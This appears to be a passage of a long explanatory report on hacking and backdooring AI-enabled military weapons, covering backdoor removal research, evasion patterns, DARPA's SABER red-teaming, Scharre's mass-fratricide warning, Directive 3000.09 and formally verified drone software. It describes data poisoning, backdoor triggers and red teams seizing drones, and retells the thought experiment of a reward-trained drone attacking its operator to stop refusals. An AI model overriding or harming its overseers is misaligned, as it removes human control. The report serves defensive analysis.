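Removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The methods in the programme could weaken a backdoor, but the defenders could never be sure that nothing remained. The owner of a suspect weapon would have to accept a less accurate model, use one that may still contain part of the backdoor, or spend the time and money to train a new one on trusted data.

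Removing a backdoor can work well under favourable conditions. Høyheim and colleagues, most of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, tested a small neural network that sorts computer traffic into harmless and malicious connections. They poisoned 1 per cent of the training data, using an unusual value in one field of each poisoned record as the trigger. The network normally caught 91 per cent of malicious connections, but only 5 per cent of those with the trigger.

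They then worked out how much each field had contributed to each decision and grouped similar decisions together. The records with the trigger formed their own group, in which the altered field had an unusually strong influence. The researchers traced the weights that carried this influence and set them to zero. Without retraining, the network again caught 91 per cent of malicious connections that contained the trigger, and its overall accuracy on clean data stayed at 99.3 per cent. The method also worked when the trigger used two fields.

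This network has about 10,500 weights and receives 121 values, so the researchers could see which value was suspicious. In an image, by contrast, a single pixel means little on its own, and a trigger may appear anywhere. The method also needs data that already contains the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model usually does not have. Høyheim and colleagues add that the method cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from a strong but innocent correlation, so an expert still has to judge each case.

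### Patterns that fool an untampered model

An enemy can sometimes fool a recognition model without tampering with it, as with the altered stop sign that Vignard describes. Specialists call this evasion. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists it separately from data poisoning and from tampering with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a November draft from the American standards agency NIST, also covers poisoning and evasion.

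| | Backdoor | Pattern that fools an untampered model |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the weapon is in use, or when its model is updated | While the weapon is in use |
| What the attacker needs | Access to the training pictures, their labels or the weights | A place in the camera's view, and usually a copy of the model or a similar one for practice |
| Choice of pattern | Largely free, since the model learns to react to it | Limited to the weaknesses that the model already has |
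| Would trustworthy training data prevent it? | Yes, if nobody alters the model afterwards | No |

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a pattern of black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is. The repeated pattern causes errors in the software that estimates depth from camera images. A drone with this weakness might crash into a striped wall even if nobody has tampered with its software or training data.

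Evasion has the advantage that an enemy can begin after the weapon appears. The enemy could start with the recognition model from a captured drone such as the Hornet, and would not need to have had access to its training data years earlier. But the pattern meant to fool the model would have to work from many distances and angles.

### SABER: testing the attacks on military vehicles and drones

Most of these experiments took place on a computer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to find out what the attacks can do to real military machines. The programme's web page says that the theoretical attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks therefore remain largely unknown.

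*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presented the plan to companies that wanted to take part. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, identified eight points at which an attacker could interfere with a military AI system, including the scenery that the cameras record, the sensors, the stored training data, the model, and the images that reach it during a mission. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argued that security research has paid too much attention to the model and too little to everything around it.

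The programme has two nine-month series of field exercises. In one, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain while a red team tries to confuse it. In the other, a drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission by itself after jamming cuts it off from its operator. The red team may combine printed patterns, hacking, radio interference and attacks on the AI.

Bastian's plan measures success by how much the vehicle slows down and how many of the drone's missions fail. The red team also scores higher if its attack takes less time and money to prepare. These measures mostly capture degraded performance. A drone that flies past its target would count as a failed mission, and so would a drone that attacks a friendly vehicle. Unless DARPA also publishes what the drone hit, the results may not show how often an attack turns a weapon on its owner.

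DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) includes backdoors in the program's plans. When an applicant asked whether the vehicles' developers would train on poisoned data, DARPA gave no guarantee but answered, "we will test poisoned data pipelines". It also told applicants to expect small recognition models, several sensors that they would have to fool together, and a human supervisor. The red team will receive more information about its target in some tests than in others, which should help settle the old objection that testers know more than a real enemy would.

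BAE Systems and the software company Kitware joined the programme this year. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware is developing attacks that work in the physical world and will take part in field tests.

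No results from the exercises are public. The participants need security clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so outsiders may never see the full results. No public field test yet shows whether a backdoor can survive the whole process from a poisoned picture to a moving military vehicle.

### No confirmed case in combat

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a backdoor or a deceptive pattern to make a weapon's recognition model attack its own side in combat. DARPA said at the start of the programme that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, though this can't rule out a secret attack or a more recent one. In remarks that DARPA published in 2025, Bastian said that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine these techniques to "cause real harm on the battlefield".

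Such an attack would be hard to recognise, because air defence crews have fired at friendly aircraft after ordinary misidentifications, and a backdoor would leave the same kind of wreckage. Weapons that choose targets with an AI model are also new, so attackers have had fewer opportunities to exploit a backdoor than to use jamming or spoofing.

To establish that an attack took place, investigators would need the exact model the weapon was running and the images from its last seconds. They could then paint out a suspicious marking and see whether the label changed from hostile to friendly. A change would show that the marking caused the error, but a pattern that fools an untampered model would produce the same result. To prove there was a backdoor, they would also have to find the poisoned training images or evidence that someone had altered the weights. A one-way attack drone usually destroys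 its computer when it explodes, and if it has no data link, its last images are lost as well.

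## The warning that hacked autonomous weapons could cause mass friendly fire

Every weapon running a backdoored recognition model would share the backdoor, so one act of sabotage could affect a whole fleet. Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous weapons bring "a novel risk of mass fratricide", in which large numbers of them might turn on their own side because of hacking, an enemy's tricks, a software error or an unforeseen situation. This was a forecast, since hardly any such weapons existed at the time. It has four premises: nobody is there to stop a bad engagement, every copy runs the same software, testers cannot check everything a complex weapon might do, and the enemy is looking for flaws.

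### Nobody to stop a bad engagement

Scharre compares two existing weapons and two hypothetical drones, all of which home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Suppose the same fault makes each of them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Likely harm before someone can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The crew fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong target, and the crew can stop firing more missiles |
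| Harpy, a one-way attack drone | It searches a wide area by itself for more than two and a half hours | One wrong target for each Harpy, and the operators may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Reusable drone with human approval | It searches a wide area and sends each target to a controller | One wrong target, or none if the controller spots the mistake |
| Reusable drone without human approval | It searches a wide area and fires by itself | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

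Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a weapon can do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the range, the rate of fire and the time people need to notice the problem. The premise is about how bad a failure would be, and he accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control.

The main military example is the Patriot accidents of 2003. Human approval did not prevent a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, but the operators could halt their batteries afterwards. Scharre argues that this kept a few accidents from becoming many. The Army put its Patriots on standby after the Tornado's loss, but a battery still shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 less than two weeks later.

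Scharre's account of that second accident is fuller than the Defense Science Board's summary. Electromagnetic interference, possibly from other American radars, probably created a false missile track. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. It is unclear why the battery's missile then hit White's jet, but the missile's seeker may have picked up the nearest aircraft. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives a different account in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). He writes that the computer labelled the jet a ballistic missile, and the operator approved the attack despite having information that it was not one. The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In both, having a person at the controls did not prevent the first bad shot, though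 it may have prevented later ones.

### The same software in every copy

Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make the same one in the same way. Identical computers can all make the same mistake. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the jets lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, and the failure nearly destroyed them. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

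But human errors are not always independent. Army investigators criticised the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question", a habit that many crews had learned in the same training. If operators shared a false map, as they could on the Army's NGC2 network, they might also make the same mistake. People are a good protection against a shared flaw only if they do not all rely on the same information.

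### Behaviour that nobody can fully test

Industry studies that Scharre cites found 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary software, and in some cases 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors even at the lower rates. Most would probably be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

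AI models make mistakes that people would not expect. In one experiment, researchers showed image recognition networks pictures that looked to humans like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An operator cannot easily predict where such a model will fail, even if it usually performs as well as a person.

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow studied systems such as nuclear power plants, in which parts affect one another in unplanned ways and one failure quickly leads to the next. Serious accidents in such systems may be rare, but they are inevitable over a long enough time. Large numbers of encounters also make rare accidents likely, as they did with Patriot in Iraq.

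### An enemy who looks for the flaw

A low accident rate in tests does not guarantee a low failure rate in battle. Unlike a nuclear power plant in normal operation, a weapon in war faces an enemy with a strong reason to search for a rare fault and trigger it at the worst moment.

Scharre describes "behavioral hacking", in which an attacker exploits a machine's predictable reactions and may not have to break into its software. A possible civilian example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, although independent researchers found that a combination of causes was probably responsible. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. Armies at war have no outside authority that can step in like this, so each would have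 to build its own safeguards.

The premises support the conclusion that mass friendly fire is possible and could be very severe, but they provide much less evidence about how likely it is. Of the thousands of errors in a large program, only a few might let an attacker change what the weapon shoots at, and an attacker who found one might prefer to disable the weapons instead. Scharre does not estimate the probability.

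### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being under an enemy's influence during a battle. If the chances are independent, the army should expect to lose control of about 10 weapons. The number will be between 4 and 16 about 96 per cent of the time. The chance of losing all 1,000 is effectively zero, at 0.01 to the power of 1,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

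Now suppose all 1,000 weapons share one flaw, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of finding it and taking over all of them. The average loss is still 10, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10, but in any single battle the army would lose either none of the weapons or all of them.

An army could also split the fleet into four groups of 250 with different software, whose flaws are independent of one another.

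| Fleet of 1,000 weapons | Average number lost | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing 250 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Four kinds of software | 10 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Using four versions of a weapon makes losing the whole fleet almost impossible, but it makes losing at least 250 weapons about four times as likely, because the enemy has four flaws to look for. Variety is worth having if an army could survive losing a quarter of its weapons but not all of them. However, it costs more, and the benefit shrinks if the four versions share a commercial part.

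An army that looked only at the average would see no difference between these fleets. If the 1 per cent applied each year, a fleet with one shared flaw would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without losing a weapon, and its owners could mistake that record for proof that it was secure.

The example makes the attacker's job too easy, because an attacker who finds a flaw in every weapon may still be unable to reach them all. If the attack works only by radio and 5 per cent of the weapons are in range, the enemy can compromise only 50 of the 1,000. An attack through the server that distributes updates isn't limited by radio range, which makes update systems a particularly valuable target. The compromised weapons would also have to find friendly forces. If all 1,000 were compromised and only 3 per cent found friendly forces, there would be 30 attacks on the army's own side,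 perhaps all within an hour.

The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody has published a measured figure to replace it. Even experts on a well-studied machine can disagree enormously about the chance of a rare disaster. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 per flight, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer.

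### "Recoding all American systems as Chinese systems"

Others had given similar warnings before Scharre's report. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, told a conference in 2015 that a hacker could make a weapon do things its operator did not want. Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They’ll Get Hacked* reports Singer's most extreme example, "recoding all American systems as Chinese systems". Singer said a computer would follow a senseless order that a person would question.

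Such an attack would need the shared flaw assumed in the calculation above, plus a way to change how every weapon tells friend from foe. A sabotaged update might make that change. Jamming could not, and false satellite signals would move the weapons without changing whom they identify as the enemy. Missy Cummings, an engineer on the same panel, objected that "we're not even close" to autonomous killing machines, because the AI was still in its infancy. Her objection is weaker now, since both armies in Ukraine have drones that can pick targets with onboard software.

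In a 2015 article in The Atlantic, Google software engineer Zach Musgrave and philosopher Bryan W. Roberts were more worried about human hackers than about a robot uprising. They wrote that AI weapons are "easily converted into indiscriminate death machines". The word "easily" goes beyond the evidence. The published red team results contain no case of testers redirecting a weapon, and the attempt to plant a backdoor in models that recognise military vehicles largely failed.

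Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, makes a different argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). An army wants its weapons to be predictable so that commanders know what they will do. But when autonomous weapons fight each other, predictability becomes an "exploitable liability", because the enemy can work out how to provoke them. This gives the army a reason to make its weapons less predictable, which also makes them harder for its own side to understand. Aguirre expects the weapons to end up reacting to one another unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene.

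Aguirre mainly fears a war that starts or grows by accident, and the article does not claim that hackers would turn weapons on their owners. But it does identify a difficulty with solving Scharre's problem through testing, which is that a weapon simple enough to test thoroughly may also be simple enough for an enemy to trick.

More recent warnings also cover civilian machines. The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025) describes a working paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about a future in which millions of AI-enabled robots act against their original programming. The possible triggers include both cyberattacks and ordinary software updates, so owners could spread the fault through their own maintenance.

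### CNA's judgement that the risk is low

In a 2018 study for CNA, Lewis concluded that four commonly voiced concerns about military AI carry little real risk, measured in outcomes such as civilian deaths and friendly fire. The concerns were that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Hacking was not one of the four, so the study does not rebut Scharre's warning.

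The rest of the study partly supports the warning. Lewis names dangers that armed forces tend to neglect, including the lack of a human operator who can step in when something goes wrong, fewer chances to communicate, and AI systems that may change after testers have approved them. Lewis thinks they can reduce these dangers but does not call the dangers low.

Lewis's best argument against the warning is that commanders decide where to send a weapon, what it may attack and which troops to keep away from it. In Afghanistan, the international force reduced the civilian deaths it caused partly by planning more carefully, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. An army could plan similarly for autonomous weapons, for example by launching them only towards areas with no friendly troops.

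How well this works against a hacker depends on what enforces the limit. If the limit is a line on a map in the weapon's memory, an intruder who controls the software can move it. A physical limit, such as a small fuel tank, is harder to hack, because a drone that can fly only 20 km cannot attack a headquarters 50 km away even if an intruder controls its software.

### Would a capable AI refuse a strange order?

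Kyle Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, defended AI weapons in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bogosian disclosed having just started work on a research proposal for the Army. Bogosian argues that a machine able to replace a soldier would have to reason about its duties and the rules of war. It would therefore probably be as sceptical of a strange or unlawful order as a soldier is, and Singer's description of computers as obedient would no longer apply.

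This may one day be true of some weapons, but it is not true of the small recognition models in today's drones, which sort images into categories and cannot assess whether an order makes sense. An attacker also does not always need to give an order. A false position or an altered image could lead even a machine that could assess orders to make a reasonable but wrong decision, just as the symbol on the screen misled the Patriot crew.

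A weapon's scepticism is part of its software, so an intruder who could rewrite the program might remove it. If every copy reasoned in the same way, one convincing lie might work on all of them. Aguirre points out that a weapon that can refuse orders might refuse genuine ones, including an order to stop, while one that cannot refuse will also carry out illegal orders. Checking that each order comes from someone with the right key would avoid part of this dilemma, unless the intruder has stolen the key.

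Bogosian argues more convincingly that a disastrous hack does not require autonomy. Fighter jets and power plants also contain computers, and someone could already kill many civilians by replacing the coordinates in a satellite-guided bomb. Bogosian says this rarely happens because military equipment is well protected and hard to reach.

The red teams' results cast doubt on how good the protection is. But weapons are hard for hackers to reach, and the absence of confirmed cases is consistent with Bogosian's view. However, the comparison with the bomb leaves out Scharre's main point. False coordinates in one bomb misdirect only that bomb, and the aircrew can stop dropping others once they learn of the mistake. An autonomous weapon with several missiles could repeat the mistake.

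### Remotely controlled weapons can be hacked too

Flying without a data link removes one way to hack an autonomous weapon, but malware can still enter during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick. The owner also gives up any chance of recalling the weapon. Some people see the ability to fly without a link as protection against hackers, but in a footnote Scharre calls choosing autonomy for that reason "a strange choice".

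Suppose an enemy has a 2 per cent chance of hacking a remotely controlled drone, whose crew would notice and stop it after one wrong strike, and a 1 per cent chance of hacking an autonomous drone, which would fire all six of its missiles. The expected number of wrong strikes is 0.02 for the first drone and 0.06 for the second, so the autonomous drone is three times as dangerous to its owner even though it is harder to hack. If the autonomous drone carried a single warhead, its expected number would be 0.01, half that of the remotely controlled drone. Scharre's warning therefore applies less to cheap one-way drones, unless an army launches very many of them at once.

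The objection is strongest where remotely controlled weapons share a control system. An intruder in a ground station that commands 50 drones might take control of all of them and lock out their operators. Scharre makes much the same point about supervised weapons, which can fire by themselves while a person watches. At least 30 countries have such weapons for defense, on crewed ships, vehicles and bases where people can physically disable them. If the supervisors were far away, they could intervene only through software, and the hack that made the weapon fire might also disable their controls.

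Another danger depends on what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. Scharre distinguishes "fail-safe" weapons, which then attack only targets that people have already approved, from "fail-deadly" ones, which start choosing targets themselves. An enemy could remove human control of a fail-deadly weapon by jamming its link, without hacking it. The jamming would not itself make the weapon attack its own side, but nobody could stop it if it did.

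### When the operator's screen is compromised

If an intruder has altered only the weapon, a person who sees accurate information about the target can refuse to approve a wrong one. If the intruder also controls that information, requiring approval helps only if the person has another source.

Scharre gives an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a weapon towards coordinates in Serbia where headquarters expected a radar. The crew watched through a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon sent it into an empty field. Nobody had hacked the coordinates, but the visual check would have worked just as well if someone had. It would have failed if an intruder had made the screen show a radar.

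Common sense is sometimes enough to catch a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

Scharre argues that people would dismiss an order to attack friendly forces, or coordinates that turned out to be their own base. The Patriot crew in 2003 had no such clue, because a single missile flying at a radar was what they had prepared for. Scharre's argument assumes a clumsy attacker, since a clever one would show the crew something they expected to see, such as an enemy truck on a road where enemy trucks often drive.

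Independent checks make such a deception harder. Bogosian explains that when artillery observers ask for fire, a separate fire direction centre checks the coordinates for friendly troops before the gun crews receive them. In the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, the computer marks the areas around friendly aircraft as forbidden, and a person confirms each target. An attacker has to defeat both checks, although one false map or radar picture might be enough if both rely on it.

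Requiring human approval for each attack can limit mass friendly fire even when a deceived operator approves the first strike, because each approval takes time. An operator who spent ten seconds on each approval could approve at most 30 false targets in five minutes, roughly how long the Gettysburg's watch officer went without ordering a ceasefire. In the same time, 1,000 autonomous weapons might all attack. The delay helps only if someone outside the compromised system can raise the alarm.

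### The drone that "killed" its operator

One story seemed to show that an autonomous weapon had already turned on its own side. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reports his talk. The passage, which Willison (2023) reproduces, describes a "simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final permission.

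The conference report later carried a correction saying that the story of the drone attacking its operator was a "thought experiment" meant to illustrate how things could go wrong. The Air Force had not run the simulation, and no drone had attacked anyone, in a simulation or in reality. In the story, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone lost its reward, so it treated the refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

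The imaginary drone malfunctioned because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, not because anyone hacked it. Such a mistake could happen in real machines that learn from rewards, and every drone with the same training would share it. But to attack its operator, a drone would also have to be able to locate the operator, attack a person and recognise that doing so would lead to fewer refusals. A model that only recognises missile sites could do none of this. The story is a useful warning to designers, but it is not evidence that hacked weapons attack their owners.

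### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) contains the American rules meant to prevent such failures. Scharre and Lewis discussed the 2012 version, which the Department replaced in January 2023.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding when and where to launch the weapon and what it may attack. The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve many types before development and again before troops receive them.

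Under the cybersecurity rules, designers must match a weapon's protection against hacking and tampering to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Testers must also check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. This addresses Scharre's fourth premise directly. But testers can only find flaws they have the time and skill to look for, and GAO's reports show that they have often had too little time.

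Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off so that they can stop it, in addition to limiting the time and area of its attacks. The directive includes the Department's ethical principles for AI, under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures don't guarantee that the off switch will work after a hack, because the weapon may carry on if the command travels over a jammed link or the intruder controls the software that receives it.

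The directive also sets no limit on how many weapons may run the same software. Even if each of the 1,000 weapons in the example met every requirement, one undiscovered flaw could still affect them all.

The May 2025 staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office limit how closely it can supervise these tests. The directive was under revision in July 2026, according to Just Security. A new version could change who must approve an autonomous weapon or how much testing it needs first.

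## A helicopter built to resist hacking: DARPA's HACMS programme

Red teams usually look for flaws after engineers have finished a weapon. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA tried to keep flaws out from the start through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and a red team to attack each version.

One of the vehicles was a small commercial quadcopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by managers of the programme, describes the first attack on the quadcopter. The red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. While the quadcopter was flying, they connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and steered the drone themselves.

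Another was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly ten metres long that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into it within an hour through errors involving third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. None of GAO's published examples went that far. The attack counts as diverting on the scale of five effects. The published accounts do not mention any attempt to fire a weapon.

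### Four rounds of attacks

The engineers added a real-time operating system, which the original quadcopter lacked, to make sure urgent tasks ran on time. They rewrote much of the drone's software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. In a typical memory error, a program receives a message longer than the space set aside for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can use this to insert their own instructions. The engineers also proved that the new drone would discard any command that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender.

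The red team kept its full knowledge of the design in later rounds. At first DARPA excluded attacks that required physical access, because it was most concerned about remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once.

| Round | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, all documents and source code | It took over the quadcopter in flight and could have diverted the Little Bird |
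| After phase 1 (quadcopter) | The same, attacking by radio | It could not break in |
| After phase 2 (both aircraft) | The same, plus administrator rights over the camera software | It destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight |
| After phase 3 (both aircraft) | Attacks from outside and from less critical parts on board | It found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt software, but weaknesses remained elsewhere |

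In February 2017 the Little Bird took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. One attack used sabotaged camera software to try to divert the helicopter into a simulated no-fly zone. Another used a virus designed to spread from a USB device, of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in, and disable the camera. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

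In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the rebuilt quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), a developer of the software that protected it, reported that they failed but did not say how long they had.

### Keeping the camera away from the flight controls

The Little Bird's original mission software was one large program running on Linux, so an intruder in one part could reach the rest. The engineers divided it into compartments using seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program may use.

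Suppose an attacker controls the camera software on the rebuilt quadcopter and wants to change the drone's course. The camera software runs in its own compartment with its own copy of Linux. The attacker can do anything inside that copy but cannot control seL4, which runs underneath it. The camera software has no direct connection to the flight computer. It can only pass messages to a separate component, which holds the encryption keys and forwards a command only if it comes from an authorised sender. The attacker cannot read that component's memory to steal the keys, and the component does not forward commands forged without them.

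The kernel enforces these limits with "capabilities", which are records of what each program may do to each part of the system. The kernel stores these records itself, so a program cannot give itself new permissions.

Separation can also protect older aircraft. Boeing's engineers first put the existing mission software into a single compartment on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. They then split the software into several compartments and rewrote the most critical ones, including communications and encryption. The camera stayed on ordinary Linux. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

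### What the proof of seL4 covers

The seL4 kernel keeps the compartments separate, so a flaw in it could let an intruder in the camera compartment reach everything else. Its developers therefore used formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification.

A test checks a program on particular inputs, whereas a proof covers every possible input. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. A proof can show by general reasoning that the answer is right for every pair.

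seL4's developers wrote a precise description of everything the kernel is allowed to do. They then proved that its 10,000 lines of C code can do only what the description allows, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked the steps. Further proofs show that a correctly configured seL4 prevents a program from changing or reading another program's data without permission. For some processors, the proof also covers the machine instructions that the processor runs.

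The proof also rests on assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly and must not have been tampered with. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must behave properly, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proof of secrecy does not cover timing, so a program might still obtain information from how long another program takes to run.

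Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. Fisher and colleagues report that the researcher John Regehr found 325 bugs by testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Some were in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but only in its model of the hardware and in a part that the proof did not cover. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no errors in the verified part.

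### What remained open to attack

In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer claimed there were proofs that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises "revolutionary advances" in security but states that the finished vehicles still had vulnerabilities. Cofer's claim holds for the kinds of flaw that the proofs ruled out, but not for the vehicles as a whole.

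Wrong specifications remained a problem. The engineers had added a geofence, a program that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, and seL4 protected it from tampering. The red team still got one aircraft to violate its geofence, because the specification did not fully capture what the designers wanted. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

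Communications were another weak point, since DARPA had left many aspects of them out of the programme. *The Fracture Project* also warns that engineers who are not experts in the tools may think they have proved more than they have. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens a drone if its owner relies on the HACMS approach alone or on in-flight monitoring software alone.

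The design offers no protection against stolen credentials. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give a military drone any order, including one that destroys it. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The drone would carry out the attacker's orders, as its specification requires.

A proof also cannot guarantee that sensor data is accurate. An intruder in the camera compartment could still send false pictures to the mission software, which checks the data it receives but might accept a convincing fake. Verified software could also correctly calculate a wrong position from spoofed satellite signals, and a geofence that relied on that position would be in the wrong place.

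Learned recognition models are even harder to verify, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like in every possible image. Engineers could prove that a program multiplies the model's weights correctly, but a model with a backdoor would also pass that check. Running the model in its own compartment could at least limit the consequences. It could still mislabel a truck, but it could not move the geofence or switch off a rule that requires human approval.

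### The cost of a proof

Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The developers spent another nine person-years improving the tools and methods. The proof had about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code.

At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying the F-35's 20 million lines of code would take 22,000 person-years. A 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in such methods, so the job would have occupied all of them for more than four years. That rate may be too high for other software, since CompCert took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues wanted to verify only part of the software anyway, and separation let them concentrate on the kernel and a few critical components and leave the camera software as it was.

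They also advised writing new code and its proof together, because working out what existing code is supposed to do is slow. This approach would have ruled out most weapons already in service, except for the parts engineers were willing to rewrite.

### Machine-written proofs and use in weapons by 2026

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 375 times the length of the original seL4 proof, although proving selected security properties is a narrower task than proving a whole kernel correct. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof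 Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, an AI-assisted system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

In November, Google DeepMind went further with the messaging service Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal's unmodified code. A computer checks the proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the desired security properties and the processor's behaviour. A mistake in those lines could produce a valid proof of the wrong property, much as the HACMS geofence had the wrong specification. People therefore mainly have to decide what the software should do and check that the specification requires it.

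Neither result concerns a weapon, but weapon makers could use the same method on old code that they cannot afford to rewrite.

seL4 itself has also improved. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains its proofs, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In June it had verified a version for real-time systems on another type of processor.

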